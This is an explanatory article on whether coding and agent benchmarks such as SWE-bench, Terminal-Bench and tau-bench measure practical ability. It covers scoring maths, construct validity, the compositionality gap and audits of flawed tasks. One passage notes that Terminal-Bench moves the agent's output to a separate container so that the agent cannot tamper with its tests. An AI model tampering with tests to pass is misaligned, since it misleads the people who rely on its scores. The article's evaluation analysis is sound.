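# Do Coding and Agent Benchmarks Measure Real Ability? Testing Skills Separately and Together

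## How coding and agent benchmarks work

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and programmers, buyers and researchers use the scores to rank models. For software work, most of these scores now describe agents. An agent is a model that can repeatedly run commands, read files, look at what happened and choose its next step, until it stops or runs out of time.

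Three skills matter in coding and agent work. *Code quality* is how readable, maintainable, well scoped and well tested code is, beyond whether it works. *Agentic execution* is carrying a task through many steps without help, which includes exploring, acting, checking and recovering from errors. *Tool use* is choosing the right outside function, program or service and calling it correctly. Software engineers routinely need all three, but many benchmarks score mainly one. Critics argue that such scores, taken separately, overstate what a model can do in practice. Whether they are right depends largely on what each kind of test checks, which is easiest to see by following one task from start to finish.

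### One SWE-bench task, from bug report to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. Users report a bug by opening an "issue". A programmer with a fix submits it as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code.

One of the tasks comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy can read tables in a plain-text format named QDP. A user reported that it crashed on a file containing the command `read serr 1 2`, because it accepted the command only in capitals. The QDP program itself ignores case, and people often type these files by hand, so the user asked for Astropy to accept lowercase commands too.

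The model receives the text of that issue and a snapshot of the repository (all of the project's code) from just before the human fix. It never sees the fix or the tests that came with it. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a maintainer would have to work from the same information. The median task has an issue of 140 words and a codebase of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines, but the human fix changes only about 15 lines in a single function.

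The model's answer is a patch, a short file listing which lines to remove and which to add. Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, found the search pattern that recognises QDP commands and changed its capitals to lower case, so the pattern matched lower-case commands but no longer matched upper-case ones. The human programmer kept the pattern and turned on a setting that makes it ignore case. The programmer's patch also made Astropy accept a lower-case `no`, which marks a missing value.

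To grade the patch, the benchmark's software takes a clean copy of the snapshot, adds the human programmer's tests, applies the model's patch and runs everything. It then consults two lists:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They show whether the patch cured the reported problem. The Astropy task has one.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after the human fix. They show whether the patch broke something that used to work. The Astropy task has eight.

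A task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes. Claude 2's patch failed the new test and some of the old ones, so it scored zero.

The published score counts only patches that solve their task and gives no partial credit. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 of Claude 2's patches by outcome. Of these, 110 solved their task, 26 passed all the fail-to-pass tests but broke an older test, 35 passed only some of the fail-to-pass tests, and 907 passed none of them.

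The tests also determine which tasks are in the benchmark. The team collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. The team then ran each candidate's tests before and after the human fix, and discarded any task that would not install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. They also discarded tasks whose tests call a function or class that the human fix had introduced, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

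A second task shows that the tests that determine the score don't check how well a fix suits the rest of the project. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a component named `HuberRegressor` crashed when a user gave it true/false data. Claude 2 wrote a new helper function to convert the data to numbers. The human programmer added an argument to a checking function that the code already called, which is shorter and fits the rest of the project. Both versions pass the one new test and the nine old ones. Jimenez and colleagues describe the model's version as correct but possibly inconsistent with the project's style and organisation.

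Later benchmarks keep this format but change the tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened for clear issue descriptions and fair tests, although auditors have since found defects in it. *SWE-Bench Pro* has 1,865 tasks, some from companies' private code, and its fixes average 107 lines across four files.

### Puzzles, terminals and tool calls

Before SWE-bench, the usual coding test was a short puzzle. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 of them. In the first, the model gets the name and description of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model writes the function's short body, and a few tests check the output. It doesn't have to search a repository, preserve existing behaviour or use tools.

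Terminal-Bench includes tasks beyond editing code. The agent works at a command line, a text interface for operating a computer. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task: a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off virtual computer with the necessary files and programs), a set of tests, and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach. The agent might have to compile a program, train a small model or repair a misconfigured system. Since version 3.0, the benchmark has copied the agent's finished files to a second container and run the tests there, so that the agent cannot tamper with them. The files may be source code, database snapshots, mathematical proofs, engineering drawings or music scores. The tests check what the agent produced, not which commands it typed.

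Tool-calling tests grade the commands a model writes. In the basic part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the model gets a user's request and descriptions of some functions, and must call the right function with the right arguments. A program parses the call and compares the function name and each argument with a list of acceptable answers. In some items, no function fits, and the correct response is to call none. Newer editions add multi-turn conversations.

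τ-bench (the first character is the Greek letter tau), which the company Sierra released in 2024, puts such calls inside a customer-service job. The agent has a written company policy and functions for looking up and changing orders or flight bookings, while a second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the company's database with the state that the correct actions would have left behind. An agent that politely refunds the wrong order fails.

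In the table below, a benchmark *grades* a skill if it checks the direct product of that skill. It *requires* a skill if a model can hardly do well without that skill but the benchmark doesn't check it.

| Format | Code quality | Agentic execution | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short puzzle (HumanEval) | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| Repository fix (SWE-bench) | ignores | requires | requires |
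| Terminal task (Terminal-Bench) | ignores | grades, by the end result | requires |
| Single tool call (Berkeley leaderboard) | ignores | ignores | grades |
| Tool calls in a conversation (τ-bench) | ignores | grades, by the end result | grades, through the database |

The puzzle row may look odd because code quality here means quality beyond whether the code works. HumanEval and SWE-bench both grade whether code works, which is a separate skill. Some of the other entries are judgement calls. SWE-bench arguably grades agentic execution indirectly, because a model that explores badly will usually submit a bad patch. But according to SWE-bench's submission instructions, the grader receives only the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch, so the grade doesn't reflect whether the model took 200 careful steps or wrote the patch in a single guess.

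### The harness around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a *harness*, which is software that gives the model instructions and tools, carries out the actions specified in its output, returns the results, and repeats the process.

The first SWE-bench runs used hardly any harness. A search program picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote one patch without running anything. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks this way. The same team's later system, SWE-agent, reached 12.47%, though with a different model as well as a different harness. SWE-bench's website describes SWE-agent as the first agent for software engineering. It gives the model a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, an editor that flags errors, and a search command. Terminus 2, the reference agent that comes with Terminal-Bench, is much plainer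 and sends keystrokes to a terminal window.

Instructions are part of the harness too. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company added a message for one coding benchmark, FrontierCode, telling the model to follow the repository's conventions, avoid unnecessary test files and aim for "clean, mergeable code".

Writers use "scaffold" and "harness" differently. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, uses "scaffolding" for what developers assemble before the first instruction arrives and "harness" for what runs the agent afterwards. Brand and Denain use "scaffold" for all of it. Benchmark makers often call their grading software an "evaluation harness", but that is a separate program. In the broad sense, the harness is everything around the model except the grader.

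An agent benchmark therefore scores a model and its harness together. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 results list both, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 34.4% in the Codex harness and Anthropic's Fable 5 scoring 33.8% in Claude Code. Finding out how much a change of harness alone can move a score takes experiments.

### Counting successes

The simplest score is the *pass rate*, the share of tasks or attempts that meet the benchmark's acceptance rule. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), for example, an agent solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, a pass rate of 58.33%.

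Models do not behave identically every time, so evaluators often run each task more than once, and then they have to decide what counts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Pass^k*, which τ-bench introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. If a model solves a given task with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

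If a model has a 0.8 chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, while its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 0.8³ = 51.2%. Pass@3 is suitable when someone can easily check the attempts and keep a good one, while pass^3 is closer to what matters for an agent that handles refunds unsupervised. Brand and Denain recommend watching pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, because it is closest to what users of coding tools experience.

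In practice nobody knows p. Evaluators run n attempts, count c successes, and ask what would happen if they drew k of those attempts at random. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

For a task with 6 successes in 8 attempts and k = 2, pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or 96.4%, and pass^2 is 15/28, or 53.6%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

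An average pass rate doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. Suppose two models both have a pass rate of 50%. Model A has an even chance on every task, so its pass@4 is 93.75% and its pass^4 is 6.25%. Model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so both figures are 50%. Real models fall in between. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for it, it should have solved about 96% within four independent attempts. Most of its failures must therefore be on tasks that it fails repeatedly. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four on the same test.

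### Which benchmarks the current model reports use

In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) found nine coding benchmarks in the reports for the three newest leading models as of October 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the table, a rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a solution, and an LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's work.

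| Benchmark | Tasks | How the grader decides | In the report for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 original tasks in 91 repositories | hand-written tests of behaviour | all three |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 command-line tasks | automated tests | all three |
| FrontierCode | 150 tasks by maintainers of 36 repositories | tests, other automatic checks and an LLM judge with a rubric | Astra, Opus |
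| FrontierSWE | 34 tasks, from scientific computing to AI research | automated checks | Opus, Gemini |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 tasks: questions about code, test writing, refactoring | automatic checks and rubrics | Astra (questions only) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 GitHub issues in nine languages | tests | Opus |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 tasks that involve images or video | tests | Opus |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 larger repository changes | tests | Opus |
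| Vibe Code Bench | 100 web applications to build from a description | a browser agent tries out the finished application | Gemini |

Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three reports. HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified, which much of the older research relies on, appear in none. Seven of the nine benchmarks score a solution only by how it behaves when run, while FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas also use rubrics that cover aspects of code quality. Tool-calling tests are missing because Berndt and colleagues collected only coding benchmarks.

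The set of benchmarks has already begun to change. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and the public results table on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists two benchmarks under agentic coding, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. The table omits DeepSWE and the SWE-bench family, and its only Terminal-Bench entry is a separate edition for scientific research. Launch tables show selected results, so Anthropic may still run the others.

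Scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.5% on the extended set of FrontierCode 1.1, according to OpenAI, and 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, according to Anthropic, although the model had not become worse. In Terminal-Bench's version numbers, a new first digit means that the tasks or the agent's working conditions have changed and everyone must run the test again. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks from 3.0, repaired 19 and gave agents a flat limit of eight hours per task. Two of the eight were removed because every current model in the comparison had solved them in all five attempts.

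## Why high scores on separate skills need not add up

Written out in full, the critics' argument runs like this:

1. Real software work usually needs code quality, agentic execution and tool use in the same job, and a failure in any one of them can spoil the result.
2. A single-trait benchmark, meaning a test whose score reflects mainly one skill, leaves the other skills out.
3. A model that does well on each skill separately may still fail a job that needs all of them.
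4. People read the separate scores as a measure of how well a model would do such a job.

Therefore, read in that way, the scores overstate what the model can do in practice.

Few people would deny that these benchmarks leave skills out, even if a SWE-bench score indirectly reflects some agentic execution. It is also easy to find narrow scores being read as measures of broad ability. Berndt and colleagues note that DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual are both meant to measure software engineering capability, and that the main result of each is a single pass rate.

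One failure can spoil some jobs but not others. A maintainer may reject a working patch because the code is messy, while someone who needs a script for one afternoon will accept messy code if it works.

The step from "may still fail" to "overstate" is weak. A model that may fail the combined job may also do fine at it, so the conclusion needs some account of how often models fail.

### Terms from psychological testing

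Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers, because nobody can observe intelligence or extraversion directly. They call the attribute a test is meant to measure a *construct*, and *construct validity* is how far a score reflects it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that validity strictly belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test. For example, a SWE-bench score can be good evidence that a model fixes bugs but poor evidence that maintainers would want its patches.

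The psychologist Samuel Messick named two main threats to construct validity. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out part of the ability. SWE-bench's tests did this when they accepted Claude 2's clumsy `HuberRegressor` fix. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores depend on something other than the ability. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at producing JSON, a data format many benchmarks require. Such a model could seem incapable of many tasks it can do. Irrelevant variance can also raise scores, as when a model has seen the answers during training.

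Three further terms describe the evidence that researchers look for:

- *Convergent validity*: tests of the same construct agree with one another.
- *Discriminant validity*: tests of different constructs agree less.
- *Predictive validity*: the score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as whether maintainers merge a model's patches.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) shows how a test can fail on discriminant validity, meaning that its results match those of tests for something else too closely. One item in BBQ, a social bias benchmark, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or simply because it reasons badly. Across 53 models, Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on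 reasoning benchmarks more closely than they matched rankings on other bias benchmarks.

In these terms, the critics allege that separate coding and agent scores underrepresent practical ability and therefore predict it poorly.

### The arithmetic of joint success

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, and a grader checks its code, execution and tool use on each one. The code is good enough on 90 tasks, the execution on 85 and the tool use on 80. On how many tasks are all three good enough?

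The model can complete at most 80 of the 100 tasks, because the other 20 have a tool failure. It reaches 80 only if its 10 code failures and 15 execution failures all fall on those same 20 tasks. If no two failures fall on the same task, 10 + 15 + 20 = 45 tasks have a failure, and the model completes only 55. If the skills are independent, so that failing at one doesn't change the chance of failing at another, the expected share of tasks completed is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 61.2%.

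For n skills with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint success ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The average of the three scores is 85%, which is higher than the upper bound on joint success. That bound is the lowest score, and the average always exceeds it unless all the scores are equal. The average therefore overstates joint success even in the best case, while the lowest score might be exactly right. The possible error grows with the number of skills. With five skills at 90% each, joint success could be anything from 50% to 90%, and would be 59% if success on each skill were independent of the others.

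In *CodeChat-Eval*, Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) had eight models solve 542 short Python problems and then gave each model nine follow-up requests per problem, such as removing comments or avoiding recursion. None of the requests should have changed what the code does. After each request, the researchers used tests to check whether the code still worked and an LLM judge to assess whether the model had followed the request.

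| | Followed the request | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Code passed the tests | 16,668 | 3,955 |
| Code failed the tests | 13,497 | 4,898 |

The models passed the tests 52.9% of the time, followed the request 77.3% of the time, and did both 42.7% of the time. Given the two separate rates, the combined rate could have been anywhere from 30.2% to 52.9%. It would have been 40.9% if the two kinds of success were independent, so they were nearly unrelated. But the judge was right in only 75 of the 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand, and that many errors could hide a stronger link.

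### Different tasks, and skills that interact

These bounds hold only if all the scores come from the same attempts at the same tasks, but published scores come from different tasks and attempts. A model that scores 90% on short puzzles and 80% on single tool calls could therefore complete 20% of a set of hard combined jobs or 95% of a set of easy ones.

A model's success at one skill can also change when the task demands another. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds instructions about style, documentation and similar matters, such as a maximum line length, to two existing sets of programming problems. The instructions did not change what the code had to do. The model Kimi K2 solved 63.6% of the contest problems without extra instructions and about 53% with five of them. On the more everyday tasks, the 31 models lost on average 5.8% of their original pass rate when all five instructions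 came at once, and 9.3% when they came one at a time. Attention to one demand may displace attention to another, but the experiment does not establish the cause. The loss was not universal, since Claude 4 Opus did slightly better on the everyday tasks with five instructions, though 9% worse on the contest problems.

*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect when models had to repair several bugs together. It uses old versions of open-source projects that contained two or three known bugs at once, each sharing a file with at least one other. In one case, from a Python library that prints tables, both fixes change the same function. The agent gets the code and a list of failing tests, and must make them all pass. If the repairs were independent, a model that fixes a share p of single bugs should fix all N bugs together with probability pᴺ. The table compares this expected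 rate with the actual results.

| Model | One bug | Two bugs: expected | Two bugs: observed | Three bugs: expected | Three bugs: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 18.9% | 17.5% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 67.2% | 61.5% | 55.1% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 86.5% | 100% | 78.6% |

Independent failure explains nearly all of the small Qwen model's decline, but none of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Fang and colleagues call a failure an "interference error" if the model can fix every bug in the group separately but not together. Where they had the data to check, such errors made up 8% of Qwen's failures, 39% of Kimi K3's and 100% of Sol's. Sol's figure was almost bound to be 100%, since it had fixed every bug when given each one separately. The result still matters because the single-bug tests could not distinguish Sol from a perfect programmer, and its failures appeared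 only when it had to fix several bugs together. However, the experiment combines tasks of the same kind, so it is only indirect evidence about combining different skills.

Interaction can also help a model. Unlike a model solving a HumanEval puzzle, an agent with a command line can run its code, read the error message and fix the mistake, so tool use can help it write correct code more often. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, even plain rewriting in response to follow-up requests occasionally repaired failing code, most often for Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B, at 12.6%. Requests that changed the code's logic were especially likely both to repair failing code and to break working code.

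Separate testing can also understate an ability, particularly when a skill depends on what the model learned earlier in the job. *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (2026) describes a small experiment that split three bug fixes into locating the fault, editing the code and writing a test. Test-writing scored worst in isolation because the model lacked information about the fault and the fix. The paper also cites Ma and colleagues, who found that five coding skills combined without harming one another after a model had trained on them jointly.

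### The compositionality gap

A model can get every step of a problem right separately and still fail the whole problem, and researchers have found this outside coding too. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions that required combining two facts. For example, to give the birth year of the novelist who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, a model has to identify John Boyne and then give his birth year, 1971. The models often got both facts right but the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues defined the *compositionality gap* as the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it gets every step right.

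Here joint success falls below the lower bound, because neither step alone tests whether the model can find the middle answer and then use it. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), studies of models' internal workings show that a model often retrieves the middle answer but its later layers do not use it.

The gap has since narrowed but not closed. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it on four kinds of question. It fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, and from 49% in GPT-4o to 18% in o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models still got up to 18% of two-step questions wrong after answering both parts correctly. Newer models can sometimes combine the steps even when they must answer immediately. In *Recent LLMs can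 do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions right.

Coding agents constantly write intermediate results into files and notes, so the original gap is less of a concern for them than it was for GPT-3. But a related problem may still affect them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models either on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on single operations improved performance on those but helped little with sequences, whereas training on sequences generally improved both. A pilot using function calls from the Berkeley leaderboard showed the same pattern.

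Their explanation is that a combined task puts a model in situations that rarely or never come up when it practises one skill at a time. Let ε be the model's error rate on separate items. For each situation, take the number of times it comes up on average in a combined task (counting only steps before any mistake) and divide by its share of the separate items. Let C be the largest such ratio. Then

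chance of failing the combined task ≤ C × ε.

Suppose a model gets 99% of separate items right, and all its mistakes involve one situation, such as a tool returning only part of a result. If that situation makes up 2% of the items, the model fails it half the time. Now suppose every combined task contains it exactly once. Then C is 1/0.02 = 50, the bound is 50 × 1% = 50%, and the model does fail half of the combined tasks. If the situation never appears among the separate items, there is no bound. He et al. show that this can happen when a task has several branches whose results must be combined, so even a perfect score on every part doesn't guarantee any level of success on the whole task.

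### The case for separate tests

The main theoretical objection is that the skills may not be very separate. If one general ability drives all of them, a model that is better at single tool calls will also be better at long jobs that include tool calls, and separate tests will be good proxies for combined ones, which cost more to run. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) supports this view, finding that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models on ten benchmarks. However, Kearns (2025) warns in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that such a factor may largely stand in for model size.

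A general ability would not refute the arithmetic, because the two concern different correlations. The statistical evidence compares *models*: those that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Joint success depends on *tasks*: whether one model's failures at different skills fall on the same ones. Take three imaginary models with these scores on the three skills:

| Model | Separate scores | Average | Joint success if failures are independent |
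|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 85%, 80% | 85% | 61.2% |
| B | 80%, 75%, 70% | 75% | 42.0% |
| C | 70%, 65%, 60% | 65% | 27.3% |

Across these models, the skills correlate perfectly, and any one of the separate tests ranks the models correctly. But the average of the separate scores overstates joint success by 24 to 38 percentage points. The separate scores are reliable enough here for a buyer who only has to pick the best model, but not for a manager deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised.

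Models' ranking on separate skills holds for combined tasks only if combining the skills affects all the models about equally, and sometimes it doesn't. Fang and colleagues had models complete computer-checked proofs about chains of functions. With one function, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 94% of tasks and Kimi K3 on 88%. With three, Sol fell to 35% and Kimi K3 to 58%.

Separate tests also help developers diagnose failures, even if they predict combined performance badly. When a model fails a combined task, the score alone doesn't show whether it misread the code, called the wrong tool or gave up too early, which a developer needs to know to improve it. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring one ability at a time where possible. Where a task unavoidably mixes abilities, they recommend running a baseline alongside it that tests only the ability the task isn't meant to measure.

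### What each view predicts

Both sides expect lower scores on combined tests, which usually demand more. A low score on a hard combined test is therefore not evidence for either. These observations would help to decide between them:

| Observation | If separate scores mislead | If one general ability drives the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Order of models on separate and combined tests | differs, even between models far apart in score | nearly the same |
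| One model's failures at different skills | scattered over different tasks | concentrated on the same hard tasks |
| Grading the same solutions for quality as well as function | changes the order of models | lowers scores but keeps the order |
| Adding a second demand to a task | hurts some models much more than others | affects models of similar strength about equally |
| Results in real work | follow combined scores more closely | follow separate scores about as well |

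Zhong and colleagues took an early look at the last row, using people's preferences as a stand-in for real work. They compared their scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote between models' answers. A weighted blend of the scores for working code and instruction-following matched the coding ratings better than either score alone. Because they chose the weights that fitted best, the blend could not have done worse than its parts, so only the size of the improvement counts as evidence. Of the two single scores, instruction-following matched the ratings better on everyday tasks, while working code did so on contest problems.

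## Reviews and audits of existing benchmarks

Comparing tests of separate skills with tests of combined skills makes sense only if each score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure and the tasks are fair. Since late 2025, several teams have checked whether existing benchmarks meet these two conditions, and many do not.

### What the makers say they measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the widest of these reviews. For it, 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, all from six leading conferences and none later than 2024. The experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what models had to do, and how the makers scored the results.

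Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the ability was treated as a composite of smaller ones. For example, "agentic capabilities" include recognising what the user wants and producing output in the right structure.

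Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues recommend testing skills separately, and these findings are not a reason to avoid doing so.

Their figures describe language-model benchmarks in general. Only 5.7% of the papers were about generating code, and all nine benchmarks in the current model reports are too new to be among the papers reviewed. Labelling the papers also involved a lot of judgement. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

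Berndt and colleagues asked similar questions about the current coding benchmarks. They left out FrontierSWE because its launch post had too little information. Of the other eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual came with an explicit statement of the ability they measure. For the rest, one of the researchers had to infer it from the task descriptions.

Five of the eight benchmarks use only a pass rate; the exceptions are FrontierCode, SWE-Atlas and Vibe Code Bench. SWE-Bench Pro describes itself as capturing the complexity and diversity of real software development, but its score is the share of repository changes that pass some tests. A model could score well and still be bad at working out requirements, designing a system or reviewing someone else's code.

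Berndt and colleagues do not conclude that any of these benchmarks is invalid, and they did not systematically check what evidence of validity the makers had collected.

### The same label on different work

A label such as "bug fixing" can cover quite different jobs. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, ran into this when they could not tell which benchmark to use to test how well agents add features. They compared 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite contain mostly bug fixes, while FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench contain mostly new features.

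For each task they took the human-written reference solution and calculated seven numbers on three axes:

| Axis | Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Entropy | how evenly the changed lines are divided among the changed files |
| Spread | Radius | the share of the project's directories that the change reaches |
| Novelty | Novelty | added lines as a share of all added and removed lines |
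| Centrality | Fan-in | the share of the project's internal imports that point to the changed modules |
| Centrality | Fan-out | the share of those imports that the changed modules make |
| Centrality | Churn | the share of commits in the past 180 days that touched the changed files |
| Centrality | Mass | the share of the project's code, weighted by complexity, that sits in the changed functions |

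For a change to n files, where file k has a share pₖ of the changed lines, entropy is

H = −(1 / log₂ n) × Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

A change split evenly between two files scores 1, a 90/10 split scores 0.47, and a change to a single file counts as 0. A patch that adds 30 lines and removes 10 scores 0.75 for novelty, even if all the added lines are comments.

Shayanfar and colleagues then combined the indicators into one number per axis, leaving out entropy because so many bug fixes change only one file. They counted two benchmarks as different on an axis only if the difference was statistically significant and at least 0.2 standard deviations. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three axes, and the two bug-fixing benchmarks differed on all three.

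Some of the differences come from how each benchmark chooses its tasks. FeatBench excludes changes that add or delete whole functions. FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines of working code and asks the model to restore the feature, so nearly all of its reference solutions consist of added lines.

The team also ran six agents, three using Claude models and three using Qwen models, on every task, for a total of 14,922 runs. All six succeeded more often on tasks with low spread and low centrality, though the associations were modest, between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. In its successful patches, Claude Opus 4.6 changed more code than the human programmers on FeatBench and less on FeatureBench.

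A threshold of 0.2 standard deviations is low, and the study does not show that models rank differently on the five benchmarks. It does give another reason an agent might disappoint in practice. If a company's typical change touches many directories and heavily used modules, scores on a benchmark of small local fixes will overstate how well the agent handles that work, however well it combines its skills.

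### Unfair tests and lenient ones

A badly built task gives misleading results, whatever skill it is meant to test. It can cause a *false fail*, where the grader rejects a correct solution, or a *false pass*, where the grader accepts a wrong one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks. The company picked the tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% is not an estimate for the other 362 tasks, because o3 solved those consistently and their tests are therefore unlikely to be impossible to pass. Some of those tests may instead be too easy.

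In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One such task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user asked for its diagrams to show type hints, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the request, so a correct fix that uses any other name crashes before the tests begin. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to discard such tasks when they built SWE-bench, but neither their filter nor the later human screening removed this one.

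In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the description. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three problems. The description given to the model covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken.

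An automated filter had first picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which the company reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task in its repository, with a researcher making the final decision, and this method marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task, and this method marked 249 (34.1%). Both methods would miss any fault that the filter had overlooked. The faults were of four main kinds:

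| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details that the description leaves open, such as a function's name | Lowers them |
| Underspecified description | The tests demand behaviour that the description omits and that a model can't reasonably infer | Lowers them |
| Misleading description | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Lowers them |
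| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested change, so an incomplete solution can pass | Raises them |

Most of the broken tasks lower scores. Low coverage, which can raise scores, was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the AI agents, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. If no model could pass a task with one of the other faults, the highest possible score would be about 75% to 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a few supposedly unfair tasks. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the human fix from training, or found the fix online.

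Two other audits of SWE-Bench Pro reached similar conclusions. The forum post *swe bench pro is even worse* reviews the whole set and judges 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Datacurve, a start-up, says the benchmark's graders produced 8% false passes and 25% false fails.

Datacurve published those figures while launching DeepSWE, its own competing benchmark. It sells coding data to AI companies for training, according to the University of Waterloo's *CS-led startup secures $17.7M to transform AI training data*. McKay's *Datacurve Raises $15M Series A led by Chemistry* also lists private benchmarks among the company's products. Datacurve therefore gains if people stop trusting SWE-Bench Pro. Still, like OpenAI, it found more false fails than false passes.

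Errors of this size would distort scores unevenly. Suppose that the grader rejects 25% of right solutions and accepts 8% of wrong ones. A model that really solves a share t of the tasks would then score

0.75 × t + 0.08 × (1 − t).

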